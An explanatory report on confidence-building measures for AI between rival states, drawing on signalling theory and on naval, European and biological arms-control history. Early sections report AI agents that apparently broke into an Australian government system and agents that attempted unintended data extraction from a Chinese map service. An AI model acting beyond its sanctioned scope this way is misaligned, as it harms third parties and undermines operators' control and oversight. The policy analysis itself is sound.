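# Confidence-building measures in international AI safety dialogues: practical cooperation and symbolic assurances

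## What is a confidence-building measure?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that lowers the risk of misperception or accidental conflict between parties that do not trust each other. Examples include a hotline between two capitals and advance notice of a military exercise. Diplomats devised most of these measures for armies and nuclear forces. Governments, research institutes and AI companies now discuss whether similar steps could keep AI accidents from growing into international crises.

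An incident from 2026 illustrates the kind of accident they have in mind. In June, AI agents run by the US company OpenAI broke into an Australian government system. AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on computers with little human direction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agents "took actions we did not intend". The company discovered the breach only in August and told Australia in September, according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026). The prime minister of Australia, a close US ally, telephoned Altman to complain.

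Suppose the system had been Chinese. Officials in Beijing would have found an intruder in, say, a hospital network, traced it to American servers, and had to judge whether Washington had sent it. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, put this case to Channel 4 News and said that each side would need a channel to convince the other that its agents had acted on their own. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP story in The Straits Times, quotes an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who found it unclear how either government would give such an assurance. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing could have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to the US and Chinese experts in *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a September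 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

In the imagined case, neither government wants a fight, and the danger comes from what Beijing does not know about Washington's intentions. A CBM supplies that information or arranges beforehand how to supply it. The United Nations' standard definition describes CBMs as "planned procedures" to prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce military tension and build mutual trust between countries. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), adopts that definition and adds that such measures do not address the root causes of a conflict. For example, two states can keep a hotline open for decades without resolving their disputes.

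The United States and the Soviet Union adopted early confidence-building measures during the Cold War, such as a direct line between their leaders in 1963 and an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972. The term entered diplomatic language in 1975, when 35 states agreed to the Helsinki Final Act. Later documents from Stockholm and Vienna extended the Act's voluntary measures.

### The main kinds

The UN keeps a repository of military CBMs that states have already tried, grouped into five categories. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the longer report that concluded the UNIDIR project, divides measures more simply into actions to take and actions to avoid. Four kinds are enough for most purposes.

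| Kind | What the parties do | Example from an older field |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Keep a line open for warnings and questions | A hotline between leaders or military commands |
| Notification and transparency | Announce what they are about to do, or share data on what they have | Notice of a planned space launch; data on biological research laboratories |
| Observation | Let the other side come and look | An invitation to a launch site or to the demonstration of a new weapon |
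| Limits on behaviour | Refrain from certain acts | A cap on how often a state may hold very large exercises |

The repository also lists training and joint research centres, which work more slowly because they rely on participants getting to know each other. Limits on behaviour are the rarest kind of measure in multilateral agreements. Puscas finds them mostly in bilateral and regional agreements, often alongside a duty to notify. The kinds overlap, since a promise to announce every large troop movement implies a promise not to make one unannounced. Puscas therefore classes as constraints only measures that explicitly call for restraint.

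### How a CBM differs from its neighbours

Arms control limits the number or type of weapons a state may have, or what it may do with them. A CBM need not impose any of these limits. Puscas (2022) states that CBMs need not restrict a country's development or adoption of AI, and that they cannot replace arms control treaties.

Most CBMs are politically binding but not legally binding, which makes them weaker than treaties, though they still have some force. UNIDIR's experts told Puscas that states react sternly when one of them suddenly drops a long-standing practice, even a voluntary one, because the others have come to expect it. Treaties can also include CBMs. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, governments exchange data on laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks.

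Verification means checking whether a commitment has been kept, using methods the checking party trusts. Some CBMs include it, but many do not. Puscas concedes that CBMs have been harder to implement and verify because they are voluntary, but observes that this has also at times encouraged states to take part and comply. The paper lists common failures that are relevant to AI: states implement measures selectively, deceive, or change course after a shift in domestic politics.

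A declaration is a public statement of principle or intent with no procedure attached. Strictly, it falls outside the UN definition of a confidence-building measure, which requires a planned procedure. Diplomats don't ordinarily make this distinction, and a government may present a joint statement as a confidence-building step in itself.

States also disagree about whether CBMs lead towards treaties or away from them. This dispute recurs in the UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which put CBMs on its timetable in 2023. Supporters of a binding instrument, including the Non-Aligned Movement, insist that CBMs must not become a substitute for one. Türkiye wants to prioritise CBMs to create the conditions for further steps. Britain argued in 2023 that a legal instrument could not replace CBMs and would need them to function in practice. Puscas notes that what each state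 says about CBMs matches its position on the treaty. A government's support for CBMs is therefore weak evidence that it wants to reduce risk, since it may also favour them to delay something stricter.

### Why governments consider the tool for AI

Part of the reason is that AI develops quickly, with new methods that no negotiator could have foreseen. Puscas considers a blanket ban on AI unrealistic. Even a successful UN agreement on autonomous weapons would leave many military uses of AI outside its scope. Voluntary measures are easier to revise, and they may be the only option available. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told AFP in The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

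AI systems also act fast. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes how one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and how the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. In *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, 2026), Jiang and Melanie Sisson of Brookings set out steps the two countries could take. Jiang's proposals include a military hotline for AI incidents, The Jerusalem Post reports. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

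Private developers complicate matters further because companies build most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and run the agents that have caused trouble so far. In a milder case in China, the AI-safety research group Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts by agents to extract data from Amap, a Chinese map service, between September 28 and October 8, 2026, most of which failed. According to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, Swarmchasers linked the infrastructure to the Chinese company Tencent. Tencent then acknowledged that agents it used for evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) had browsed the web in ways it did not intend, and said it had found no sign of deliberate targeting.

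In the Tencent case outsiders raised the alarm, and in the Australian case the developer knew nothing for about two months. Governments can share over a hotline only what they know, and neither Washington nor Beijing can vouch for agents that a company has lost track of. Some states have tried to learn more themselves by founding AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Several have since changed their names, including Britain's, which is now the AI Security Institute.

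AI models are harder to count than the troops and weapons covered by older agreements. The UN keeps a register of conventional arms, and the European measures set thresholds in troops and battle tanks. An AI model is a file that its owner can copy any number of times, and an outsider who looks at the data centre where it runs learns little about what the model can do or is doing. In 2013, a UN expert group on outer space distinguished measures that deal with capabilities from measures that deal with behaviours. The second kind is more practical for AI, because rivals can agree on what to do when a model misbehaves even though they can hardly inventory each other's models.

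AI can also produce a misperception without any intrusion. In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to combine open and secret intelligence and write up the result. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer US review found the mistake. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) and Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* relay this account from CNN's sources. Better communication with Beijing might not have helped, since US commanders who believed the report would have had little reason to believe a Chinese denial.

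Shen Yi, also of Fudan University, concluded instead in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the two countries need mechanisms to keep technical failures from becoming security crises. Shen argued that they can build these mechanisms without sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. The argument suits Beijing, but it is consistent with UNIDIR's general description of CBMs.

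### Who does the talking

Diplomats sort international dialogues into tracks. Track 1 dialogues are between officials, like the intergovernmental AI dialogue that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch in May 2026. Track 2 dialogues involve only outside experts, and track 1.5 dialogues include both officials and outside experts.

The best-known track 2 series on AI began in October 2019 between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Its participants cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf, so they are free to try out ideas before their governments have settled on a position. Some of these ideas reach the governments. The series helped to prepare a meeting between the two governments in Geneva, according to Tech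 Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. The summary of Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast on the series, says that "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has kept it going, which is a fair description of how CBMs work in general. Companies have also taken part, and OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on CBMs for AI in 2023.

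### Practical and symbolic measures

Since governments use the same label for very different things, it helps to put three questions to any measure:

1. Does it name an act, and an actor who must carry it out?
2. Can the other side see whether the actor did it?
3. Does failure cost the actor anything?

The questions about the act and its visibility condense a test that Puscas reprints from the 2013 expert group on outer space. The test covers who should implement a measure, what exactly they should do, and why, when and how they should do it, then covers the same five points for demonstrating that they did it. It doesn't cover what a party would lose by breaking its promise. That question belongs here because a suspicious rival learns very little from a promise that can be broken without consequence.

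A practical measure specifies an act and who must do it, and leaves evidence that the other party can examine, while a symbolic measure only states an intention. Without such evidence, a party that fails to follow through rarely faces consequences, because nobody can see the failure.

Advance notice of space launches, which the same UN group recommended, is an example of the practical kind. The launching state has to send the notice, and other states with the right sensors can compare it with the launch, which is hard to hide. A state that omits the notice faces no court penalty, but it risks a rival mistaking its rocket for a missile.

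The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, is much closer to the symbolic end. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI of any kind. Bessent's statement specifies no office or procedure. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or that an officer once switched the system on. Jiang had warned of this problem two months earlier, when he urged a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The statement also gives neither country a way to look inside the other's command posts, so a breach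 could go unnoticed and have no consequences. It may still have some value, because officials on both sides can quote it when they argue for something firmer.

Most measures fall somewhere between these two. When a government files its yearly data under the Biological Weapons Convention, other governments can see that it filed, but not whether it left anything out. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 calls for a specific act, communicating when something goes wrong. But Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP quotes in The Straits Times, asked before the Shenzhen meeting whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end. Defining the term and naming an office on each side would make the channel much more practical. Regular test calls, which both sides could log, would also help.

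## When does an assurance tell a rival anything?

Even a well-designed incident channel can't show that the messages sent through it are true. In the imagined hospital case, Washington could use it to tell Beijing that a company's agents had acted on their own. Such a message is an assurance, meaning any word or act intended to convince another party that one will behave safely or with restraint. A government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so Beijing needs some reason to think that a guilty government would have said or done something different. Political scientists and economists have studied where such reasons come from, mostly with simple models of two wary players.

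### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the premise that no world authority can enforce promises between states. Each state therefore has to protect itself, and many of the steps that make it safer make others less safe, which is the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could threaten Germany's trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

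The dilemma depends on uncertainty about a rival's intentions, which leaders rarely know. Neither state would need to arm if both knew that the other was content with what it had, and arming would be the obvious response if both knew that the other was greedy. Even a correct judgement of a rival's intentions today may be wrong in a few years.

Jervis uses the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau, to illustrate the problem. Hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Everybody prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts his companions will chase the rabbit. For states, Jervis ranks mutual disarmament first, being the only one armed second, an arms race third, and being the only one disarmed last.

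Two governments deciding whether to hold back a dangerous kind of AI could have the same preferences. The invented numbers below illustrate what one government gains in each case.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Government races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability the government assigns to its rival showing restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 50% likely to show restraint will therefore race, even though it would prefer that both hold back, and a rival that reasons the same way will race too.

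Assurances are meant to raise *p*, but governments can also change the payoffs. If better defences made restraining alone worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Jervis recalls a similar argument from around 1960, when some American analysts wanted the Soviet Union to protect its missiles better because a less vulnerable rival has less to fear from cooperating.

### When words are enough

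Cheap talk is a message that a sender, sincere or not, can send without giving anything up. It can still inform the receiver. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm that wants to give a demanding job to an able worker and an easy job to a less able one. If the worker also prefers the job that suits her ability, she will describe that ability truthfully and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from her claim.

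Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to what people say about their plans. A message is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, would want to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two colleagues want to eat together and one names a restaurant, the message passes both tests. If two governments want a working hotline and tell each other which offices will answer it, their messages also pass, because neither gains by giving the other a wrong number.

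A promise of restraint passes only one test in the AI example. A government that expects its rival to believe the promise and hold back will want to keep it, because mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3. But a government that plans to race also wants its rival to believe the promise, because racing alone is worth 3 and racing against another racer is worth 2. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk achieves nothing in a stag hunt of this kind. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that the argument has force but suspect that talk would still help the hunters cooperate a great deal. They cite experiments in which talking beforehand helped players coordinate in other games. These results give their view some support, but the players were not rival states with their security at stake.

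Farrell and Rabin describe a result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which a speaker with a limited incentive to exaggerate can still convey some information if the message is imprecise. The further the interests of speaker and listener diverge, the less precise a believable message can be. A vague communiqué may therefore be the most that two rivals can credibly tell each other, although governments also have less defensible reasons to be vague.

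Talking can also fail when both parties want an agreement. If each prefers its own version, they may keep announcing incompatible plans. Washington and Beijing, for example, could both want a common definition of an AI incident but fail to agree on one because each keeps announcing its own.

Washington's denial about the hospital network fails the self-signalling test, because Washington would want Beijing to believe the denial even if it were false. Beijing needs some other reason to believe it, such as records it can examine.

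### What a costly act adds

A costly signal is an act that would burden an insincere sender more than a sincere one. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for leaders to send one. They can sink costs at the start, for example by mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking.

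Showing peaceful intent is harder than showing resolve. A leader who means to carry out a threat may lose nothing by announcing it, but the best-known ways to reassure a rival, such as cutting forces, require sacrifices even from an honest government. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explains how reassurance can work anyway. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state that only wants security can take a cooperative step that exposes it to some risk, in the hope of more cooperation later. If an expansionist state would refuse the same risk, the other side can learn from the step which kind of state it faces. An earlier article, *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, states the condition that trustworthy actors must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

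Kydd's example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who reduced the Soviet hold on Europe through a series of steps, many of them unilateral, that an expansionist leader would not have taken. These steps eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers. Kydd uses the history to illustrate the theory and does not claim to have tested it. He also argues that distrust can be justified, as when an initially trusting United States became wary of the Soviet Union early in the Cold War.

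Scholars disagree about how often this route is available. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe one camp that thinks states must always assume the worst about each other, and another that thinks a peaceful state can always find a signal that gives up enough to be credible without being too risky to send. They add that little empirical work exists on when peaceful states manage to build trust.

### A declaration and a visit from testers

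The AI example shows how much the choice of signal can matter. Assume that a sincere rival always restrains and an insincere one always races, so the government's belief that its rival is sincere equals *p*. The government starts with a belief of 0.5, as if it had drawn its rival at random from 100 sincere and 100 insincere ones.

Suppose the rival issues a declaration of restraint. All 100 sincere rivals would do so, and so would 90 of the insincere ones, because a declaration is easy to make. Of the 190 rivals that make the declaration, 100 are sincere, so the government puts the probability that its rival is sincere at 100/190, or about 0.53. This is well below 2/3, so the government still races.

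Now suppose the rival lets outside testers examine its most advanced models. All 100 sincere rivals accept, but only 30 of the insincere ones do, because the others fear what the testers would find. The government's belief that its rival is sincere rises to 100/130, or about 0.77. Restraint is now worth about 3.08 and racing about 2.77, so the government restrains.

The calculation depends on what share of insincere rivals would accept the visit, not on how burdensome the visit is. With a starting belief of 0.5, an act is enough to reach the threshold if all sincere rivals and no more than half of the insincere ones would perform it. Repeating the declaration is a poor substitute. Seven declarations would reach the threshold if each one deterred a tenth of the remaining insincere rivals, but a government willing to sign one empty declaration will probably sign the next.

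The government's initial belief also matters. If it starts at 0.3, the same visit raises it only to about 0.59, so the government races. Rivals that trust each other least need the most revealing acts, but they are also the least likely to allow them.

A government that puts the probability of its rival's restraint at 0.77 still faces nearly one chance in four of restraining alone and getting nothing. Jervis warns against being too understanding of a rival, citing British leaders in the 1930s who treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances and whose policy helped to destroy Europe.

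### Kinds of cost in AI

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies the theory to AI. It uses Fearon's two kinds of cost and two more developed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021).

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Examples in AI from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models; votes in international bodies |
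| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does next | Licensing rules for algorithms; large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Over time, as the commitment continues | Continuing verification; accounting for the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover some of the cost | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost could make a signal more credible when they were high. Reducible costs could do so even when low, which makes them attractive to governments that want to reassure a rival without incurring high costs.

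The examples in the table differ in how well they would separate sincere governments from insincere ones. A government set on racing may build a large testing facility anyway, because testing also helps developers make better models, so its rival learns little from the spending. The rival would learn more from a strict licensing law if the law slowed the companies a racing government depends on. Domestic policy has built trust abroad before, as when Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser cracked down on the country's Communists in 1958 and US officials became more willing to repair relations.

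A tied-hands assurance depends on someone being willing to punish a broken promise. Research on past crises suggests that domestic publics rarely punish leaders this way, and that authoritarian governments don't interpret democratic leaders' public threats as the theory expects. That research concerns threats rather than assurances, but it gives Beijing little reason to assume that American voters would enforce a pledge about AI.

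Markets may punish leaders more reliably. *Decoding Intentions* concentrates on what governments and companies do themselves, whereas *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, models firms that make expensive changes because they expect two states to cooperate. In the model, a leader who truly wants cooperation can reveal this with an announcement that costs nothing, if competition forces firms to make costly enough changes in response. An AI declaration might work this way, but only if it led companies to change their plans, for example by reorganising their research or supply chains.

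### Where the theory runs into trouble

A sincere rival faces the same dilemma and may race because it doubts the government, so it is optimistic to assume that sincere rivals always restrain themselves. In the example, the visit from testers is enough only if a sincere rival restrains itself at least 87% of the time, since 0.77 × 0.87 is about 0.67. Each side therefore has to show both that it is peaceful and that it believes the other is. Jervis observes that voicing suspicion can do damage, because a hunter who hears that his companions doubt him has more reason to expect them to leave.

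Sincere rivals may also turn testers away to protect secrets. If only 60 of the 100 sincere rivals accepted, along with the same 30 insincere ones, the belief that a rival is sincere would be 2/3 after a visit and about 0.36 after a refusal. Refusal would therefore count against the 40 sincere rivals that were only protecting secrets.

The other side also has to learn of an act and interpret it as intended. If a rival cancels a dangerous project in secret, the government's belief stays at 0.5. If the rival announces the cancellation, officials may suspect another motive. Altman and Quek (2024) argue that much of what scholars interpret as states sinking costs to show resolve has other plausible explanations, such as an attempt to shift the military balance.

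Survey experiments give mixed evidence on how people judge signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found that both of Fearon's kinds of signal affected how members of the Israeli parliament and the public assessed a state's resolve. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found that the US public had a negativity bias, taking other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility more readily than it believed other signals. Such a bias works against reassurance, which relies on people giving a rival credit for restraint.

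People can interpret the same safety decision very differently. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April 2026 the US company Anthropic published a 244-page report on its model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. It gave selected technology partners access so that they could prepare their defences. In *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, commenters argued over the company's statement that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. One reading was that the policy had failed to restrain the company. Another was that Anthropic had responded sensibly to a specific danger. Officials in a rival state, with less context and more suspicion, could easily disagree as much.

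Even a signal that everyone reads correctly goes out of date. Testers can report only on the model they test, and its developer may already be training the next one. Jervis makes the same point about governments, whose leaders cannot bind their successors or even their own later selves. If the government in the example sees a one-in-seven chance that a sincere rival will change course before the next model, its estimate of the probability that the rival will show restraint falls from 0.77 to about 0.66, just below the threshold. One visit from testers would then not be enough, and the rival would have to keep inviting them back.

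### When racing alone pays more

All these difficulties concern what the government believes. A different one arises if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because leaders expect a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, and restraint is still worth 4*p*. Restraint would be worth at least as much as racing only if *p* were at least 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a government certain that its rival will restrain does better by racing, since it gets 5 instead of 4.

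The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. A promise to restrain is now neither self-signalling nor self-committing, and a visit from testers doesn't help either, because it changes only *p*. Farrell and Rabin note that people who play this game for moderate stakes often cooperate if they expect the other player to, apparently because they value cooperation itself. This gives little reason to expect cooperation when leaders believe that national survival is at stake.

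Repeating the game can restore the case for restraint. Suppose each government restrains until the other races, and then races for good. A government that breaches first gets 5 instead of 4 in that round, but both governments get 2 instead of 4 in every later round. A breach therefore brings no net gain as long as each round matters at least a third as much as the one before. This holds only if both governments can detect a breach and the lead gained in one round is not large enough to end the contest.

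Jervis recommends inspection, and splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can see what the other did before risking more. Two governments could exchange test results on one AI model before they discuss limits on the next. Smaller steps also reduce what either side can gain by cheating at any one time. If they lowered the payoff from racing alone from 5 back to 3, a visit from testers could again persuade the government to hold back.

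## Have confidence-building measures reduced risk in other fields?

Governments have tried Jervis's two remedies, inspection and small steps, in agreements on warships, armies, biological laboratories and hacking. Only the naval and hacking agreements have incident counts from before and after. Both counts fell, but something other than the agreement could explain part of each decline.

### Incidents at sea

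In the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy, and its ships and aircraft began to meet American ones all over the world. Each side shadowed the other to gather intelligence and to intimidate. In 1967 Soviet and US warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The collisions caused only dents and damaged guardrails, but Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, said that future guidance to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet navy, replied that it was easy to imagine what would happen if warships began shooting whenever they collided. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010) uses the exchange to show how a minor accident could have become an act of war between nuclear powers.

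Washington proposed talks in 1968 and Moscow accepted in 1970. Naval staffs negotiated the text in two sessions of nine days each, away from the political limelight, according to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It left both fleets at their existing size and allowed them to go on watching each other. The Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, lists the main provisions:

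- Ships take steps to avoid collision, and a ship on surveillance keeps a safe distance from the ship it is watching.
- Ships that manoeuvre near one another use accepted international signals.
- Neither side simulates attacks on the other, lights up the bridges of its ships or performs aerobatics over them.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
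- Naval attachés in the two capitals pass on information about incidents, and the two navies meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

The agreement doesn't define a safe distance in metres, relying instead on good judgement and general principles (Chai 2003, *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*). Chai, a commander in Taiwan's navy, thinks this made the rules easy to turn into orders for captains, although he would want fixed distances in sensitive waters around Taiwan.

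The annual review gave the general rules some force. Each navy sent its complaints to the other's attaché well before the meeting, so the accused side had time to investigate. Officers could bring photographs, videotapes, sea charts and navigation logs to the meeting. When the evidence showed who was at fault, Chai reports, the offending side usually acknowledged it and took action. The first review also led to a 1973 protocol forbidding simulated attacks on the other side's non-military ships.

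Chai takes the best-known figures from Sean Lynn-Jones's 1985 article *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. The two navies had more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s. Between June 1982 and June 1983 they had about 40 potentially dangerous ones, according to the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, who credited the agreement. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, gives the same fall from 100 to 40 but dates it to the first two years. Either the count dropped quickly and then stayed level for a decade, or one of the dates is wrong. "Serious" and "potentially dangerous" may also be different categories. Neither author says how often the two navies met, so these numbers can't be converted into a rate of incidents per encounter.

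Other evidence suggests that behaviour improved. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 US and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposing sides, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. The dissertation *Cold War at sea* finds that, with small exceptions, both navies continued to behave correctly in the 1980s, even though changes in US strategy were bringing them into closer contact. Political relations had soured after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and they soured again after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Better relations could therefore explain the early success, since the agreement was itself a product of a thaw, but not the navies' behaviour in the 1980s.

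Some of the exceptions were serious. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing exercises in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American ones that were asserting a right of passage off Crimea. The agreement covered only the high seas, according to a book review from the US Air Force's Air University, so the rules in these disputed coastal waters were unclear. But the annual meeting still took place four months later, and Griffiths credits the admirals' frank discussion there with helping the two governments settle the dispute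 the following year.

Some of the improvement might have come without an agreement. Many Soviet captains in 1967 were young and had little experience of close manoeuvres, and they presumably got better with practice. New international collision rules came into force in 1977. Each navy also had its own reasons to avoid losing expensive ships. *Cold War at sea* partly addresses these doubts by comparing the naval channel with ordinary diplomacy. Protest notes and UN debates had produced mixed results when the two countries clashed in the air, whereas the navy-to-navy channel did more to change behaviour. The comparison can't rule out the other causes, but it gives some reason to think the agreement helped.

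In 1998 the US and Chinese defence departments agreed to consult each other on safety at sea, but they did not adopt detailed rules like those in the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with a US surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. Griffiths concludes that the 1998 agreement seems to have done nothing to prevent or resolve the incident.

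Disagreement over rights at sea may matter more than the weaker text. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who worked on the 1998 agreement, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted free access to the oceans, while the United States and China disagree about what foreign forces may do off China's coast. Rules for following a ship safely help little when one side believes the ship has no right to be there. Pedrozo therefore opposed copying the 1972 agreement for China, whereas Griffiths wanted the United States and China to learn from it.

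The older agreement outlasted the Soviet Union. US and Russian naval officers were still holding annual consultations under it in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021), less than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Notice of troop movements in Europe

European governments feared that a military exercise might hide preparations for an attack, or that a neighbour might mistake a real exercise for an attack. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 therefore asked states to announce their largest exercises. Later agreements in Stockholm and Vienna made the system stricter.

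| | Notice of an exercise | Observers | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helsinki, 1975** | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | Optional | None |
| **Stockholm, 1986** | 42 days, from 13,000 troops | Required from 17,000 troops | Up to three a year in each state, with no right to refuse |
| **Vienna Document, 2011 version** | 42 days, from 9,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops | As in Stockholm, plus visits to check the data that states exchange |

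The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which oversees the Vienna Document, says the document aims for early warning and transparency rather than geographical limits on forces. States exchange data every year on their forces' organisation, manpower and major weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*, a state that enlarges a combat unit for more than 21 days has to report the change, and some neighbours have agreed on lower thresholds with each other.

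It is hard to say what these measures achieved during the Cold War. Records of notices and inspections can show that states followed the procedure, but not that any of them would otherwise have panicked. The two blocs never fought in Europe, but nuclear weapons could also explain that. The Soviet Union accepted inspections on its territory only in 1986, when Gorbachev had begun to change its policy. The inspections were partly a result of that change, though they may also have helped persuade Western governments that it was real.

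The system's weaknesses became clearer in 2014. The Vienna Document normally requires 42 days' notice of large exercises, but a state can announce an exercise as it begins if its own troops had no advance warning. This exception lets governments test whether their forces are ready, but it also lets them move large forces without the usual notice. Russia ordered such a readiness check near Ukraine that February, as its forces were taking control of Crimea. Ukraine then used the Document to invite unarmed military observers from other countries, but armed men turned them back at the entrance to Crimea.

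Efforts to tighten the rules ran into disagreements about what else should change. In 2012 a resolution before the OSCE's parliamentary assembly called for lower notification thresholds. The rules had last been comprehensively updated in 1999 (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information*, 2012). The PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, suggested that Russia could ease some Western concerns without revising the Document by being more open about its readiness checks. It wanted any revised Document to include concessions to Russia, including data on forces that rotate through European countries and inspections of US missile defence bases.

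The notification threshold was still 9,000 troops in February 2022, when Russian forces assembled in Belarus for an exercise. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania invoked the Vienna Document and asked Belarus how many troops, tanks and aircraft were involved. Russia's ambassador to Belarus said on television that the forces were below the threshold and "therefore there is nothing to worry about", according to the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*. Two weeks after the request, Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus.

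The Vienna Document was of some use in these crises. It gave the Baltic states a recognised way to ask for an explanation, and even an evasive answer was informative, much as a refusal to admit testers would be in the earlier AI example. Satellite images had already shown the build-up, though, and better notice would not have changed Russia's plans. A notification system can correct a mistaken fear of attack, but it can at most add to the warning when the fear is justified.

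### Declarations on biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful uses (United Nations, 2025). It provides no inspectors. Instead, the members agreed in 1986 to declare certain facilities and activities, and they have exchanged these declarations every year since 1987.

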